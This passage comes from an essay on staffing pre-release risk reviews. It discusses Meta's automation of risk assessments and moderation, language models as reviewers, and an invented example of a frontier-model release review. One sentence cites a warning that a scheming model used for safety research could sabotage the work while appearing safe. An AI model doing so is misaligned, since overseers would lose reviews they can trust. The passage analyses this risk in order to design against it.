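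The company could also give a full review to two of the 16 small changes, chosen at random. This would add 108 hours a year, and any particular misclassified update would have only a one-in-eight chance of being chosen. Over several years, though, the company would get some idea of how often it misclassifies updates.

### Using AI for the first pass

Meta has gone further than sorting and automated part of the review itself. Internal documents seen by Allyn and Bond showed it planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements before launching. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the system's decisions on projects that no person had assessed,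 but the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta disputed this account. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said people would write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and software would apply them. Anything the software flagged or the rules didn't cover would go to a person.

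The two accounts could both be true, because software can give an instant decision by applying rules that people wrote. But the software also has to detect when no rule fits, based on the product team's description of its own project. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, a critique by a privacy campaign group, argues that risk assessment takes several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. A questionnaire can leave out much of that context.

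In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites a New York Times report. Reviewers may also have lost authority. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report by The Information that privacy teams might no longer decide whether to delay a launch.

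In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026), the executive in charge, writes that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. He says experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start, but by March 2026 AI was doing a first pass in most cases and experts were double-checking it. Automating the preparation seems sensible. He claims that reviews have become faster and more accurate, but gives no error rates, so outsiders can't check this.

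In June 2026 Meta suspended a programme that monitored its employees' laptops, after it exposed private messages and performance data to other staff. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked* reports that the chief technology officer admitted the rollout had not met the standards set by Meta's privacy review. It is unclear whether AI took part in that review. The failure seems to have come after the review, when nobody made sure the programme met the standards. A process that relies on product teams to confirm their own compliance could fail in the same way.

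Meta has published more figures on content moderation, where AI decides whether posts break its rules. In its tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Employees were less positive, and one said they had several times gone to raise a problem with a moderation team and found the whole team gone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). Even if Meta's figures are right, they are weak evidence about AI releases. A company can check thousands of moderation decisions against the right answers, but it releases few frontier models and may not find out for months that a review missed something.

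*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested this more directly by using language models to review assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. It wrote review criteria as formal rules and turned them into instructions for the models. It concluded that language models can be effective assistants, with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 doing best. Today's models are much more capable, so a current tool might do better. But formal rules are best suited to finding faults in the document itself, such as a claim with no evidence attached. A model that reads only the safety case can't discover that engineers have switched off the confirmation prompts described in it.

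Such tools free experts' attention only if the company lets experts spend the saved time on checking. In the earlier example, a part-time expert spent five of her six hours reading, which left her a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If an AI summary cut her reading to two hours, she would have four hours for checking and a 33% chance of finding it. With these numbers, the summary would have to hide about 70% of flaws before she did worse than without it. But if the company gave her three releases to review in the same six hours, reading the summaries would leave her no time for checking.

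Meta claims that its experts now focus more on new and serious risks, and some may well do so. But it also cut reviewers' jobs, so it probably used at least part of the saving to reduce staff. An AI company that uses its own models as reviewers faces a further risk. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model used for safety research could undermine the work while appearing safe. A company should therefore not rely on a model, or one closely related to it, to summarise the evidence against that model.

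### One release under a combined arrangement

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is much better at biology than its predecessor. To use invented numbers, the company has two full-time reviewers, three experts who have Fridays set aside for reviews, and a board of five people with other jobs. One of the full-time reviewers classifies the release as large, so it gets a full review.

| Role | People | Hours each | Total hours | Work |
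|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated reviewers | 2 | 40 | 80 | Classify the release, read all the reports, write questions for the experts and assemble the file |
| Part-time experts | 3 | 12 | 36 | Answer questions on biology, cybersecurity and model testing |
| Board members | 5 | 6 | 30 | Read the file, question the reviewers and decide |
| All roles | 10 | – | 146 | |

The evaluators hand over their finished reports on a Monday. An AI tool from another developer lists claims that lack evidence and results that have changed since the last model. The dedicated reviewers read the reports in full and check the list against them. By Thursday evening, each expert has received a few specific questions and the relevant test records.

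The experts work all of that Friday and half of the next. They spend two of their 12 hours looking at whatever they like in the full reports, in case the reviewers have asked the wrong questions. The board is due to receive the file on the third Monday and meet that Thursday. The launch is planned for the fourth Monday.

On the second Friday, the virologist notices that the model got a low score for planning experiments because the test cut its answers short. She asks the evaluators to run it again, and the new results arrive the following Thursday. She needs six more hours to review them, which brings the whole review from 146 hours to 152, and her next protected day is Friday. The company's rule is to postpone a launch if the experts haven't finished, so the board meeting and the launch both move back a week. The new results show that the model plans experiments much better than first reported.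 The board approves the launch but restricts the biology features to vetted laboratories.

If the date had been fixed, the board would have met on the day the new results arrived, before the virologist had studied them. Its members could still have asked for a delay, but they would have had to argue against a launch everyone expected.

The rule needs limits so that a trivial question can't hold up a release. Homewood and colleagues consider a similar problem, in which an outside review finds that a company isn't following its safety policy. Even their most thorough approach delays certain actions only until the company complies in key areas. Similarly, an open question about pathogens should delay the launch, but an unfinished comment on the system card's wording shouldn't. The expert would have to write down what is unfinished and how long she needs. After two postponements, the board could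 bring in another expert or restrict the release. An urgent security fix could go out immediately, with the full review to follow.

The rule helps only if experts admit that they haven't finished. An expert who is holding up a launch may feel the same pressure as the Army officers who signed for work they hadn't done. The dedicated reviewers could announce the delay without naming her, but there are only three experts, so her colleagues could probably guess who it was.

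The arrangement also has limited capacity. Two releases like this in a month would take 24 of the roughly 35 hours each expert has on protected Fridays. If both releases needed six extra hours from the virologist, she would run out of time, and any other release that needed her would have to wait until the next month.
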